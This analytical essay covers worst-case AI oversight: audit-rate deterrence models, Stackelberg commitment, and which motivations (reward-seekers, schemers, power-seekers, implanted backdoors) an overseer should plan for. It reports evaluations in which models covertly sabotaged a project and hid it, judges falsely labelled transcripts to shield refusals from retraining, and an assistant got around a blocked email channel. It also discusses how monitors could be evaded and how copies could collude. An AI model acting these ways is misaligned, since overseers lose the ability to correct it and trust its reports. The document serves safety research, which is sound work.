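# Constructing and sizing the set of AI motivations that worst-case oversight must defend against

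## What does the overseer choose, and what does the set of motivations do?

Worst-case oversight is a way of supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system without knowing its motivations. A company that deploys an AI system controls many of the conditions it works under, such as how often somebody checks its output, which tools it can reach, and what happens when a check finds sabotage. The company knows much less about the motivations that training has produced. The overseer (the company, or whoever sets the checks) therefore writes down a set of motivations the system might have and looks for a rule that works against all of them, rather than designing for a single guess.

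The approach borrows from game theory, which studies situations where one party fixes a rule and another responds to it, and from robust optimization, which picks the decision whose worst outcome across a stated range of conditions is least bad. A *commitment* is the oversight rule that the overseer fixes before the AI acts, such as an audit rate, a scheme of rewards, or limits on access. A *disposition* is what an AI system aims at, including how its aims change with context, so a system that does routine work honestly but sabotages safety research has a single disposition covering both. A *type* is a disposition paired with a capability level. Capability matters because a system that wants to subvert a task is more dangerous if it can hide its tracks. The *uncertainty set* contains every type against which the commitment must perform acceptably.

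Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which motivations to include in the uncertainty set, but it helps to understand first how a given set affects the overseer's decision.

### Committing before the AI acts

Game theorists call the underlying model a Stackelberg game. The party that moves first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model assumes that the leader cannot go back on its commitment and that the follower sees the commitment before moving (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*).

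Conitzer gives a small example of how a leader can gain from commitment. The leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. Up always gives the leader one unit more than Down, so a follower who expects Up plays Left, and each side gets 1. If the leader can bind herself to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. If she instead commits to playing Up with probability 49 per cent and Down with probability 51 per cent, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49. Announcing Down without being bound to it would achieve nothing, since the follower knows that the leader would gain by switching back to Up.

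The lottery works because the follower learns the probabilities but not the draw. Likewise, an AI system may know that the overseer audits a quarter of all tasks without knowing which quarter. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who makes the announced probabilities credible with a "roulette wheel", a randomizing device whose odds the other side can verify. One of the paper's applications is the theft of nuclear material in small amounts over time. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that this kind of commitment does not hurt the leader, whose payoffs are at least as high as in a Nash equilibrium of the same game (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own).

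The model has only recently been applied to AI oversight. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose allocating auditors and evaluators with the methods that the US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used to schedule patrols. But the attackers in the paper are mostly people who poison training data or probe for weak spots, and the paper avoids attributing agency to the AI system itself. Treating the AI system as the follower is a further step, and it raises the question of what it means for an AI system to respond to an incentive.

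*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Under this definition, training under an audit rule can by itself push a system toward behaviour that is rewarded under the rule. If the overseer introduces the rule after training, the system has not been shaped by it in this way, so the assumption that the system is a follower who responds optimally depends on what the system knows about its situation and how well it reasons.

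### The robust problem

A *best response* is the action that serves a given type best once the commitment is known. With that term in place, the overseer's problem fits on one line:

*V*(*T*) = max over *x* in *X* of [ min over *t* in *T* of *u*(*x*, *BR*(*x*, *t*)) ]

In the formula, *X* is the set of rules available to the overseer, including not deploying the system, and *x* is one such rule. *T* is the uncertainty set and *t* is one type in it. *BR*(*x*, *t*) is the best response of type *t* to rule *x*, and *u* is the overseer's payoff from the rule and the AI's response to it. For each rule, the overseer works out how every type would respond and finds the lowest resulting payoff. The overseer then chooses the rule whose lowest payoff is highest. That payoff, *V*(*T*), is the *robust value*.

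Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, state the problem in nearly this form, with a set of possible payoff functions for the follower in place of *T* and, where that set is infinite, an infimum instead of a minimum. They separately model a follower with limited capability, who looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and judges what comes after by a rough evaluation that the leader does not know exactly.

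In the formula, each type chooses its response after the rule is in place and its own motivation is settled, so different types may respond quite differently to the same rule. Kroer and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which a single response has to be best for every possible follower, and rejected it because such a response often does not exist. The overseer only has to make sure that each prediction in the set is tolerable, not predict what the AI will do. The AI needs no theory of what the overseer wants, because the rule is already fixed.

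Adding types to *T* can never raise the robust value. For any given rule, the minimum is then taken over both the old types and the new ones, so it either stays the same or falls. Since no rule's minimum rises, the highest minimum across the rules in *X* cannot rise either. The robust value stays the same if, under the rule already chosen, the new types do no worse to the overseer than the old ones did. It falls if a new type would exploit that rule and no other rule in *X* achieves the old value against the enlarged set.

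For a given set of AI abilities, the robust value never drops below the *security value*, which is the most the overseer can guarantee against an AI whose interests are exactly opposed to the overseer's. This is because no type with the same abilities can do the overseer more harm than an exact opponent. Conitzer notes that against such an opponent, the best commitment is the strategy that maximizes one's worst outcome.

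The alternative is to put a probability on each type and maximize the average payoff, which is workable where somebody can defend the probabilities.

### An audit example

A small example makes the effect of the set visible. Its numbers are illustrative, and no measurement of any AI system stands behind them.

An AI system does a stream of tasks, and the overseer audits a share *q* of them, which lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.5*q* per task. An audit of a subverted task detects the subversion with probability *d* = 0.8. Honest work is worth 1 to the overseer, caught subversion is worth 0 because the overseer throws the work away, and uncaught subversion is worth −10. Not deploying the system is worth 0.

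A type gains *b* from subversion that goes uncaught and loses *p* if the overseer catches it; honest work brings it nothing either way. A subverted task is caught with probability *qd*, so subversion pays the type (1 − *qd*)*b* − *qdp* on average. That is zero or less exactly when

*qd* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *p*).

An AI of this type stays honest when this condition holds. This follows the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues base their model of AI training on the same comparison.

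One possible set contains only a reward-seeker, an AI that wants its work to score well. With *b* = 1 and *p* = 4, it gains a little from cutting corners and loses a lot from a bad mark. The right-hand side is 1/5, so *qd* must be at least 0.2 and the audit rate at least 0.25. The overseer then gets honest work at an audit cost of 0.125, and the robust value is 0.875.

The set now also includes a power-seeker, an AI that seeks resources or influence for later use, with *b* = 3 and *p* = 1. It gains more from a successful subversion and loses less if detected, so the right-hand side becomes 3/4 and the audit rate must rise to 0.9375, or about 0.94. At that rate both types work honestly, and the robust value is 1 − 0.46875, or about 0.53. The following table gives the overseer's payoff at several audit rates.

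| Audit rate *q* | Payoff with the reward-seeker | Payoff with the power-seeker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 (subverts) | −10 (subverts) | −10 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 (honest) | −8.125 (subverts) | −8.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 (honest) | −6.25 (subverts) | −6.25 |
| 0.9375 | 0.53 (honest) | 0.53 (honest) | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 (honest) | 0.5 (honest) | 0.5 |

Leaving the power-seeker out of the set raises the overseer's payoff by about 0.34 per task if no such AI exists and lowers it by more than 8 if one does. A compromise also gains the overseer very little. An audit rate of 0.5 is twice what the reward-seeker requires, yet it doesn't deter the power-seeker from subverting every task. Audits can't make subversion harmless either. With *d* at 0.8, even a full audit misses a fifth of it, and the average payoff is −2.5. Deploying the system is therefore worthwhile only if the rule deters subversion,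 and some sets contain a type that no audit rate can deter.

Which types are in the set matters much more than how many there are. In this example, a type affects the calculation only through its ratio *b*/(*b* + *p*), and the highest ratio in the set determines the audit rate. Adding a third type with *b* = 1 and *p* = 1 changes nothing once the power-seeker is in the set, because the third type requires a rate of only 0.625. Even if the overseer replaced the two named types with every combination of *b* between 1 and 3 and *p* between 1 and 4, the worst combination would still be *b* = 3 with *p* = 1, and the robust value would still be 0.53.

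The motivations in a set can also vary in ways that do not affect the rule. If the loss from detection is always four times the gain from success, the ratio is 1/5 for both a petty saboteur and an ambitious one. Von Stengel's inspection game has a similar property over many periods. He lets the penalty for a violation grow in proportion to its reward, and the inspector's best schedule then does not depend on how many violations the other side intends or on the reward for each. Capability, by contrast, would enter the audit example through *d*, since an AI that hides its work better is less likely to be detected. For now *d* is the same for both types.

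The example also shows how much the overseer gains from being able to commit to an audit policy. Suppose it instead decides task by task whether to audit. If the AI were always honest, audits would waste money, so the overseer would stop them, and the AI would then subvert. Von Stengel's general result for two-by-two inspection games gives the equilibrium. Facing the reward-seeker, the overseer still audits a quarter of tasks, but the AI now subverts one task in sixteen. The overseer's average payoff is about 0.31, compared with 0.875 with commitment. Facing the power-seeker, its average payoff is also about 0.31, compared with 0.53 with commitment.

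Agarwal and colleagues encountered this circular problem in a system where the auditor is itself a model in training. Heavier penalties deter the model that does the work, but they also remove the auditor's incentive to check it. To address this, they used an outer program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, it cut hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52 per cent compared with their best baselines. The result supports the idea that behaviour in training follows audit incentives, although a small model writing wrong code is quite different from deliberate subversion.

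### Ties and near-ties

At an audit rate of exactly 0.25, the reward-seeker's average payoff is zero whether it chooses honesty or subversion. Both are best responses, so *BR*(*x*, *t*) is not unique, and the formula needs a convention for breaking ties. A *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a *weak* one breaks them against her. Kroer and colleagues use the strong convention, as do the figures above.

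The choice of convention greatly changes the overseer's payoff at the threshold but barely changes the best payoff it can approach. If the indifferent reward-seeker subverts, the overseer's payoff at a rate of 0.25 is −8.125. At 0.26 the AI strictly prefers honesty and the payoff is 0.87. Von Stengel uses this to justify the favourable convention, since an inspector who faced violations at the threshold could stop them by raising the inspection rate slightly. Under the unfavourable convention, the overseer can get arbitrarily close to 0.875 but never reach it, because lowering any rate above 0.25 slightly, while keeping it above 0.25, would improve the payoff. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) accordingly defines the pessimistic value as a supremum, a least upper bound that need not be attained by any commitment.

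The same gap appears in a model of benefit fraud. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) let an agency commit to audit probabilities for different claims and assume that claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. They prove that an exactly optimal audit policy may not exist and give a fast algorithm that comes within any chosen margin of the best value. In the basic model, the worst case is over how claimants coordinate and break ties, not over their types, which follow known probabilities.

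Ties at the optimum do not depend on the particular numbers chosen here. For almost all payoffs, the favourable and unfavourable tie-breaking conventions give the leader the same value, a result that Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, trace to von Stengel and Zamir. They add that, for almost all payoffs, if the best commitment involves genuine randomization, the follower has another best response to it that leaves the leader strictly worse off. In the audit example, this happens because each audit costs money, so the overseer cuts the rate until the AI is only just willing to be honest. If the AI is dishonest at that rate, the overseer loses 9 units with the reward-seeker and 3.5 with the power-seeker, while an extra percentage point of audits costs 0.005.

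A margin therefore seems to protect the overseer at little loss, and two lines of work bear on how large it should be. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) drops the assumption that the follower optimizes exactly. The follower may take any action whose payoff is within a small tolerance of the best, and the leader plans for the one that harms the leader most. This widens the range of actions each type might take but doesn't change the list of types. In the audit example, a tolerance of 0.1 raises the required rate from 0.25 to just over 0.275 for the reward-seeker and from 0.94 to about 0.97 for the power-seeker. At a tolerance of 0.2, even auditing every task fails to deter the power-seeker, because auditing only weakly deterred it to begin with. The robust value of 0.53 doesn't show this weakness.

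The assumption that the AI knows the rule is also in doubt. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies a follower who infers the commitment from a limited number of observations, and concludes that the standard Stackelberg commitment usually fails even when the uncertainty is small. It fails when the commitment is random and the leader's payoff jumps at the threshold, and the audit rule has both features. A reward-seeker that has watched 20 tasks under an audit rate of 0.25 will have seen four or fewer audits about 41 per cent of the time. If it treats that frequency as the true audit rate, it concludes that subversion is worthwhile. The overseer's average payoff is then about −2.9 instead of 0.875.

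Kim and colleagues assume that the adversary observes the overseer's rule, and describe this as a conservative design principle because a policy that survives leaks should also do well when the adversary knows less. This reasoning is sound when oversight works by catching an adversary who would attack regardless, since not knowing the rule can only hinder the attack. But when oversight works by deterrence, an AI that underestimates the audit rate is more dangerous than one that knows it. The overseer then has reason to make the rate known and verifiable, and to set it somewhat above the threshold for deterrence.

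## Which motivations belong in the set?

In the audit example, adding one power-seeker raised the required audit rate from 0.25 to about 0.94. The overseer therefore needs a reason to include or exclude each type. Nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's motivations from its internal workings, so the candidates come from arguments about what training tends to produce and from observed misbehaviour. To judge a candidate, the overseer has to know what the system wants, how it responds to audits and rewards, and whether copies of it would cooperate. Cooperation matters because a developer may use one copy of a model to check the work of another.

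### Motivations that score well in training

Much of the behaviour of current AI systems comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers score what a system does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen asks which motivations would survive this process best. He describes a causal chain in which an action earns reward, the reward strengthens whatever tendency produced the action, and that tendency then has more influence on what the system does in deployment. This influence can in turn lead to other outcomes, such as long-term power.

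Mallen's *fitness-seekers* want reward, reinforcement or deployment for its own sake. A *schemer* wants a later outcome that these can lead to, and behaves well in training as a means to it. The remaining possibility is a *kludge*, a mixture of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, although none of them concerns the score.

The best-known fitness-seeker is the reward-seeker of the audit example. It wants a high reward on the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a reward with its current one. It strongly wants to avoid a bad mark, so audits easily deter it where they can detect the fault. Developers may also be able to expose it with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the system control over its own training inside an isolated container. If the system believes the offer, a pure reward-seeker sets its reward to the maximum even if it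 expects the developers to withdraw it afterwards, because nothing after the episode matters to it.

Some fitness-seekers may care about even less than an episode. In basic policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the process strengthens the action at step *t* in proportion to its return:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is a factor that discounts later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return. A system that wants return on its current action then behaves like one that wants reward on the episode, so training cannot select between them. They could still differ in how dangerous they are, because a single action is rarely enough to seize control of anything. A system that cares only about its current action would need to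 collude with itself across many actions, even though it chooses each one selfishly.

A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work, and it will give up reward to stay in use. In an honest test, it would decline the offer and keep its motivation hidden. The threat of withdrawal can deter it from misbehaving while detection is likely, but developers who rely on noticing misbehaviour may never identify it. Mallen considers it the fitness-seeker most similar to a schemer, though it cares about influence over a shorter period.

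These variants would also behave differently as monitors. A reward-seeking monitor gains nothing by hiding a copy's misbehaviour and risks a low score for doing so. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent if it expects a report to get both copies withdrawn. Mallen does not rely much on selfishness as a protection, because a copy that seized control could easily reward every copy that had helped it, and the other copies may anticipate this. An overseer who includes reward-seekers in the set should therefore include ones that cooperate with each other.

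There is a good deal of evidence for something like fitness-seeking. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen points to current systems that hard-code answers to test cases, train on the test set or play down problems in their work. He describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, names three conditions for scheming: the system understands that it is in training and what training rewards, it cares about outcomes beyond the episode, and it expects good performance now to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a system seeks reward to hide its goals, behaves well wherever it expects an audit to catch misbehavior, and has reason to weaken the oversight of future systems. In his later essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith writes that copies of one model are more likely than different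 models to share long-term goals, which would give them a reason to cooperate, but that each copy might instead want power only for itself.

Kludges are harder to characterize because their drives serve no central aim. One drive might be a habit of writing expected answers into code when a test is faulty. Mallen suspects that such drives are less dangerous than fitness-seeking, since they involve less ambition and may stop working together in unfamiliar circumstances. Audits and rewards would affect each drive separately, and copies of the AI would share the same habits but might have no reason to help each other. Evidence for kludges is hard to isolate because a kludge and a fitness-seeker can behave identically in training.

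Mallen expects real systems to have mixed motives. A reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would still take the offer in an honest test, because the immediate reward outweighs that interest. But that interest could determine what it does when sabotage has little chance of affecting its reward. The overseer should therefore not assume that a system identified as a reward-seeker has no other motives.

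### Context-dependent and implanted motivations

Some misalignment appears only in particular circumstances, in a system that otherwise works honestly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such misalignment in frontier models from six developers. They simulated workplaces, had an auditing model play the people in them, and searched the transcripts for harmful behavior.

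In one scenario, a model running experiments for an AI company objects to a project that it believes will remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, the model reported a successful run and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions before release.

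Only one of the other 11 models interfered covertly, and it did so once in 20 runs. Models far more often interfered openly, blocking or altering the work without permission but telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.

Another of their experiments is relevant to whether models would cover for each other. Models acted as judges and had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls. When the prompt attached the training penalty to the "compliant" label instead, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent.

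A separate version of the experiment let the judges decline to give a label. Most Claude judges usually declined, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent of calls.

The judges' reasoning often referred to protecting the refusals, and their labels changed with the stated consequence. A monitor that shares a principle with the model it checks may protect that model without any communication between them, whereas a reward-seeking monitor reports a copy because it cares only about its own reward. Under the original prompt, judges from four other developers gave the wrong label much less often, in 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of calls. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the result does not show that the other models would be reliable on transcripts about other values.

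Access limits may not contain such a motive either. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant in a fictional Anthropic team and found evidence that the company had overstated the safety of a new model. It reported the problem internally, and leadership told it to stand down. After the simulated email system blocked its message to outside auditors, it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee, explained how she could raise the matter externally and helped her write a post. An access limit that covers only the AI's own messages would not have prevented this.

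Small changes in context can also reverse what a model does. In a scenario where a startup founder conceals a payment to himself, GPT-5.5 tampered with company records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it warned the investors while he was away. A label such as "obedient" or "principled" would fit only some of these runs.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and tuned their scenarios on particular models, so the rates are rough and can't be used to rank the models. The models may also have recognized the tests. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in an evaluation. The experiments show that frontier models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in real work.

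An implanted motivation is one that a person or another model puts into a system on purpose, for example by tampering with its training data. It can have almost any content, so whoever implants it can choose a trigger that is unlikely to occur in an audit and an aim that the overseer's rewards do not affect. If the motivation is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), every copy of the model has it, and the copies may cooperate if the implanted aim requires it.

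The evidence here is indirect. The mislabelling experiment shows a possible mechanism, in which a judge that gives false labels influences what a later model learns. Mallen also describes how an aim could spread between running copies of an AI through shared memory or messages, and cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. He presents this as a trait that arose by accident and then spread, so it illustrates how an aim might spread but isn't evidence that anyone implanted one.

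### Existence and frequency

A list of conceivable AI motivations has no natural end, and an overseer who included them all might find no rule that works. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) offers a way to choose among them by separating two arguments for assuming the worst.

If ten people check an AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers, an AI that is working against its overseer will look for an action whose danger they would miss. Oversight can therefore fail even when only a small share of the AI's possible actions would be devastating, because the AI selects for those actions and needs only one that the checkers would miss.

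The second argument is that training does not select for the motivation that would hurt the overseer most. If half of the motivations that training might produce were safe, and all were equally likely, the system would have an even chance of being safe. The risk therefore depends on how common the bad motivations are.

The formula for the robust value contains both situations. The best response *BR*(*x*, *t*) describes an AI that optimizes, so the overseer should assume it finds any harmful action that serves it. The minimum over types is a precaution, because training draws the type from some distribution and no opponent selects the worst one. The overseer therefore needs some reason to think a motivation is likely before adding it to the set, but needs no such reason to consider an action available to a type already in the set.

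The audit example gives a rough idea of how likely a motivation must be to belong in the set. Leaving out the power-seeker raises the overseer's payoff by 0.34 per task if the AI is a reward-seeker and lowers it by 8.66 if the AI is a power-seeker. Even an overseer who cares only about the average payoff therefore does better by planning for the power-seeker when its probability is above 0.34/(0.34 + 8.66), or about 4 per cent. This threshold depends on invented payoffs, but the example shows that an unlikely motivation can belong in the set when the harm is large and guarding against it lowers the payoff only slightly.

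Carlsmith tried to estimate the corresponding probability for schemers. His case for expecting them is largely a counting argument. If performing well in training is an effective way to gain power later, a very wide range of long-term goals would lead a system to perform well. Goals that produce the same performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might therefore produce a schemer because so many different goals would lead a system to scheme.

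Carlsmith's main doubts are about whether scheming would serve a system's goals and whether training would select against it. Training keeps modifying a system even while it performs well, so a schemer might fail to preserve the goal it is scheming for. A schemer also has to reason about when to behave and when to defect, which uses computation that could have gone into the task. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith estimates that this extra reasoning uses about 0.1 per cent of the system's computation, while having a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters.

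Selection can also outweigh a very large difference in the number of goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other suitable goal, 100 training updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would offset the difference. Mallen makes a related argument in favour of fitness-seekers, which is that a schemer's extra reasoning might wither if training never uses it.

In November 2023, Carlsmith weighed these arguments and put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. The estimate was for a system somewhat better than human level that was aware of its situation, had coherent goals, and had been trained with the standard methods of the time on long, varied, real-world tasks. He called the number a gut judgement. It is now mainly of historical interest and does not measure any system in use in 2026. But if the payoffs in the audit example were realistic, a reader who thought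 the estimate five times too high would still include the schemer in the set.

Some rare dispositions deserve more weight than their frequency in training suggests, because developers test their systems and train against the misbehaviour they notice. Mallen argues that this tends to remove fitness-seekers that are easy to notice and to leave influence-seekers, schemers and reward-seekers that hide their aims. A disposition that is rare at first could therefore be common among the systems developers deploy.

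Rare dispositions can also matter when an AI is used at scale. A disposition that appears in one out of 100,000 tasks will appear about ten times in a million. If each occurrence does limited harm, the overseer can treat this as an ordinary error rate. But if one instance can pass an ambitious aim to other instances through shared memory or messages, a single occurrence may be enough to cause serious harm.

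Frequency is also the wrong test for implanted motivations, because a person or model choosing what to implant may deliberately pick a disposition that the overseer left out as too rare. The overseer instead needs to estimate whether anyone has both the access and the desire to implant a motivation.

Unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris thinks a terrorist is not very likely to join a team of data labellers and poison an AI's training data, but he suspects there are about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63 per cent. An overseer who excluded every scenario for being unlikely would therefore probably have excluded one that happens.

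### Conditions for power-seeking

Carlsmith gives a more detailed test for power-seeking types. He asks what must be true of an AI before it would try to gain power in ways its developers did not intend, and groups the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require that an AI can form plans and choose between them, that its plans drive its behaviour, and that it carries them through. It must also consider plans that involve seizing power. The motivation conditions require it to care about outcomes in the world and to look far enough ahead to acquire power and use it. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes might benefit from more computing power but not have time to steal it.

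Carlsmith thinks that developers will meet most of these conditions while building useful agents, and that current agents already meet several, at least weakly. He is less sure about the time horizon, since many valuable tasks are short. The agency and motivation conditions can therefore exclude a power-seeker from the set for narrow systems or brief tasks, but they give much less reason to exclude one when the overseer deploys an agent to run a project for months.

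The remaining factor is the AI's incentives. An AI seeks power only if its best plan for doing so looks better to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system to steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money given that she would have to live on the run (ambition), how much she dislikes lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears failure (failure aversion).

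The audit example compresses these quantities. The gain *b* combines ambition with inhibition, since a type that dislikes deception gains less from deceiving successfully. The loss *p* represents failure aversion, and satisfaction is zero because honest work brings the AI nothing. Suppose the overseer now gives the AI something it values at *s* for every task on which it detects no subversion. The AI forfeits *s* when the overseer catches it, so the condition for honesty becomes

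*qd* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *p* + *s*).

With *s* = 1, the power-seeker's threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/5, and the required audit rate falls from about 0.94 to 0.75. So how hard a type is to deter depends partly on what the overseer can offer it. An AI with modest wants is easier to satisfy than one that would accept only control of the world's resources.

Carlsmith criticizes the habit of relying entirely on either perfect motives or restrictions that hold against any motive. People ordinarily prevent crime by both teaching children that it is wrong and making it difficult. But he notes that inhibition and failure aversion both restrain an AI less when it can take over easily and by many routes, because it need not fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Whether it attempts a takeover then depends on its ambition, so the case for including power-seeking motivations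 in the set depends on how capable the overseer assumes the AI is.

### Whether the worst type covers the milder ones

One reason to think the milder types need not be listed comes from cryptography. Shlegeris describes how cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that keeps messages private in that case also works when nobody is listening. By the same reasoning, an overseer who plans for a schemer would also be safe with a reward-seeker.

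Mallen agrees that safeguards that work against a hostile and coherent AI also help against fitness-seekers, but he argues that planning only for schemers misses several ways in which fitness-seekers could contribute to humans losing control. His analysis is speculative, as he acknowledges, and its strength depends on how a given safeguard works.

Some safeguards limit what an AI can do. If an AI has no access to a system and no way to obtain it, its reasons for wanting access do not matter. A rule that makes even the most harmful available action tolerable covers every AI with the same abilities, whatever its motivations. The cryptographers' reasoning carries over to safeguards of this kind.

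Safeguards that work by deterrence are different, because types differ in which penalties they care about. Suppose the overseer responds to detected subversion only by withdrawing the AI from use, without changing its score for the current task. In the audit example, the power-seeker loses 1 unit from withdrawal, so an audit rate of 0.9375 still keeps it honest. The reward-seeker cares about its current score, so it loses nothing. Its *p* falls from 4 to 0, which raises the *qd* needed to deter it, *b*/(*b* + *p*), to 1. Since *qd* cannot exceed 0.8, no audit rate deters it. It subverts every task, and the overseer's average payoff is −2.97 instead of 0.53.

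The milder type is now the worst case. If the overseer adds a bad mark to the withdrawal, the reward-seeker's loss returns to 4 and one rule stops both types. For deterrence, then, a worst-case set covers milder types only if the rule that stops the worst type also stops them. This was true in the original audit example because a single ratio ranked the types from easiest to hardest to deter, but there may be no such ranking when the penalties are of different kinds.

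Listing the milder types does no harm if the rule already stops them, but leaving them out makes the robust value too high if it doesn't.

The first harm Mallen describes is "Potemkin work", in which a fitness-seeker does well only on what somebody might check. Research on AI safety is harder to check than research that makes AI more capable, where developers can run an experiment and see whether performance improves. Careless AI labour could therefore slow safety research more than capabilities research.

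A schemer could do equally poor safety research on purpose, so a set that contains a schemer in a sense contains this harm. But if the overseer's payoff *u* counts only incidents such as theft or sabotage, it leaves this harm out. The fix is then to include the quality of hard-to-check work in *u*, because adding more types to the set would change nothing.

Motivations may also change during deployment. A fitness-seeker that finds no reward to pursue might reflect on what it wants, or an ambitious task might lead one copy to adopt an ambitious aim. That copy has a reason to spread the aim, and copies that care only about their current reward have little reason to resist. Tests at the start of deployment could therefore correctly identify a mild type and still be a poor guide to how it will behave later. The set needs either to include dispositions that can change in this way or to come with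 a rule that treats every copy as hostile from the start. Mallen considers the second option more cautious than this risk requires, because at first only a few copies would be hostile and the monitor would probably not be among them.

Fitness-seekers are also open to manipulation because they are easy to satisfy. An outsider, or another AI, could promise a reward-seeker a high reward in return for help. In the audit example, a promise that raised its gain from successful subversion from 1 to 12 would make it as hard to deter as the power-seeker. Above a gain of 16, no audit rate would deter it. Such a promise might be very easy to keep, because anyone who controlled the system could set its reward to any value. The overseer therefore has to include rewards that others might offer when it calculates *b*.

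The last harm arises when a fitness-seeker becomes capable enough to take control. It may want only a high score, but it depends on people to keep giving it one. Mallen argues that taking control could at some point become the more reliable way to secure the score, even though people could have provided it very easily.

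## How capable should the assumed adversary be?

A fitness-seeker that would take control if it could is dangerous only once it is capable enough to do so. Developers already apply this reasoning to other motivations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in the model in some limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or working out its own situation.

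Motivation and ability can also change separately. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios. It also reports notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as its predecessors on Google DeepMind's tests of the abilities that scheming requires.

### Pairing motivations with abilities

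An overseer who considers five possible AI motivations and four levels of ability could put all twenty combinations in the uncertainty set, but some of them make no sense. For example, a schemer has to understand that it is in training, so it can't lack all awareness of its situation.

An overseer should estimate an AI's ability to hide its behavior separately for each motivation, because that ability depends on what the AI is hiding. A reward-seeker may only have to hide a shortcut in one piece of work, while a power-seeker that copies its own weights to an outside server has to get past access controls and keep the transfer out of the logs. The same model might manage the first and fail at the second, so a single estimate could misjudge its ability.

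The overseer also needs to assume a limit on the AI's abilities, though not on its motivations. If the AI's abilities are fixed, the overseer can guarantee at least the security value whatever the AI wants. But if the AI might be able to defeat every check, the only safe choice is not to deploy it, and the overseer learns nothing from studying its motivations.

### When audits detect less

In the audit example, the detection probability *d* has so far been 0.8 for both types. Suppose the AI becomes better at hiding its work and *d* falls to 0.5. Honesty still requires *qd* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *p*), so the reward-seeker now needs an audit rate of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The power-seeker would need 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which is impossible because the overseer cannot audit more than every task. Since *q* is at most 1, a type is deterrable only if

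*b*/(*b* + *p*) ≤ *d*.

| Type | *d* | Audit rate needed | Overseer's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Reward-seeker | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Power-seeker | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Power-seeker | 0.5 | 1.5 (impossible) | 0 (not deployed) |

With the power-seeker in the set, the robust value falls only from 0.53 to 0.5 as *d* drops from 0.8 to 0.75. Just below 0.75 it falls to 0, because the overseer then does better not to deploy. An overseer who missed the change and kept auditing at a rate of 0.9375 would average about −3.5 per task at a *d* of 0.74.

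The table also shows why the pairs matter. A set with the reward-seeker at 0.5 and the power-seeker at 0.8 has a robust value of 0.53. Adding the power-seeker at 0.5 lowers that value to 0, so the overseer needs good evidence before leaving that pair out.

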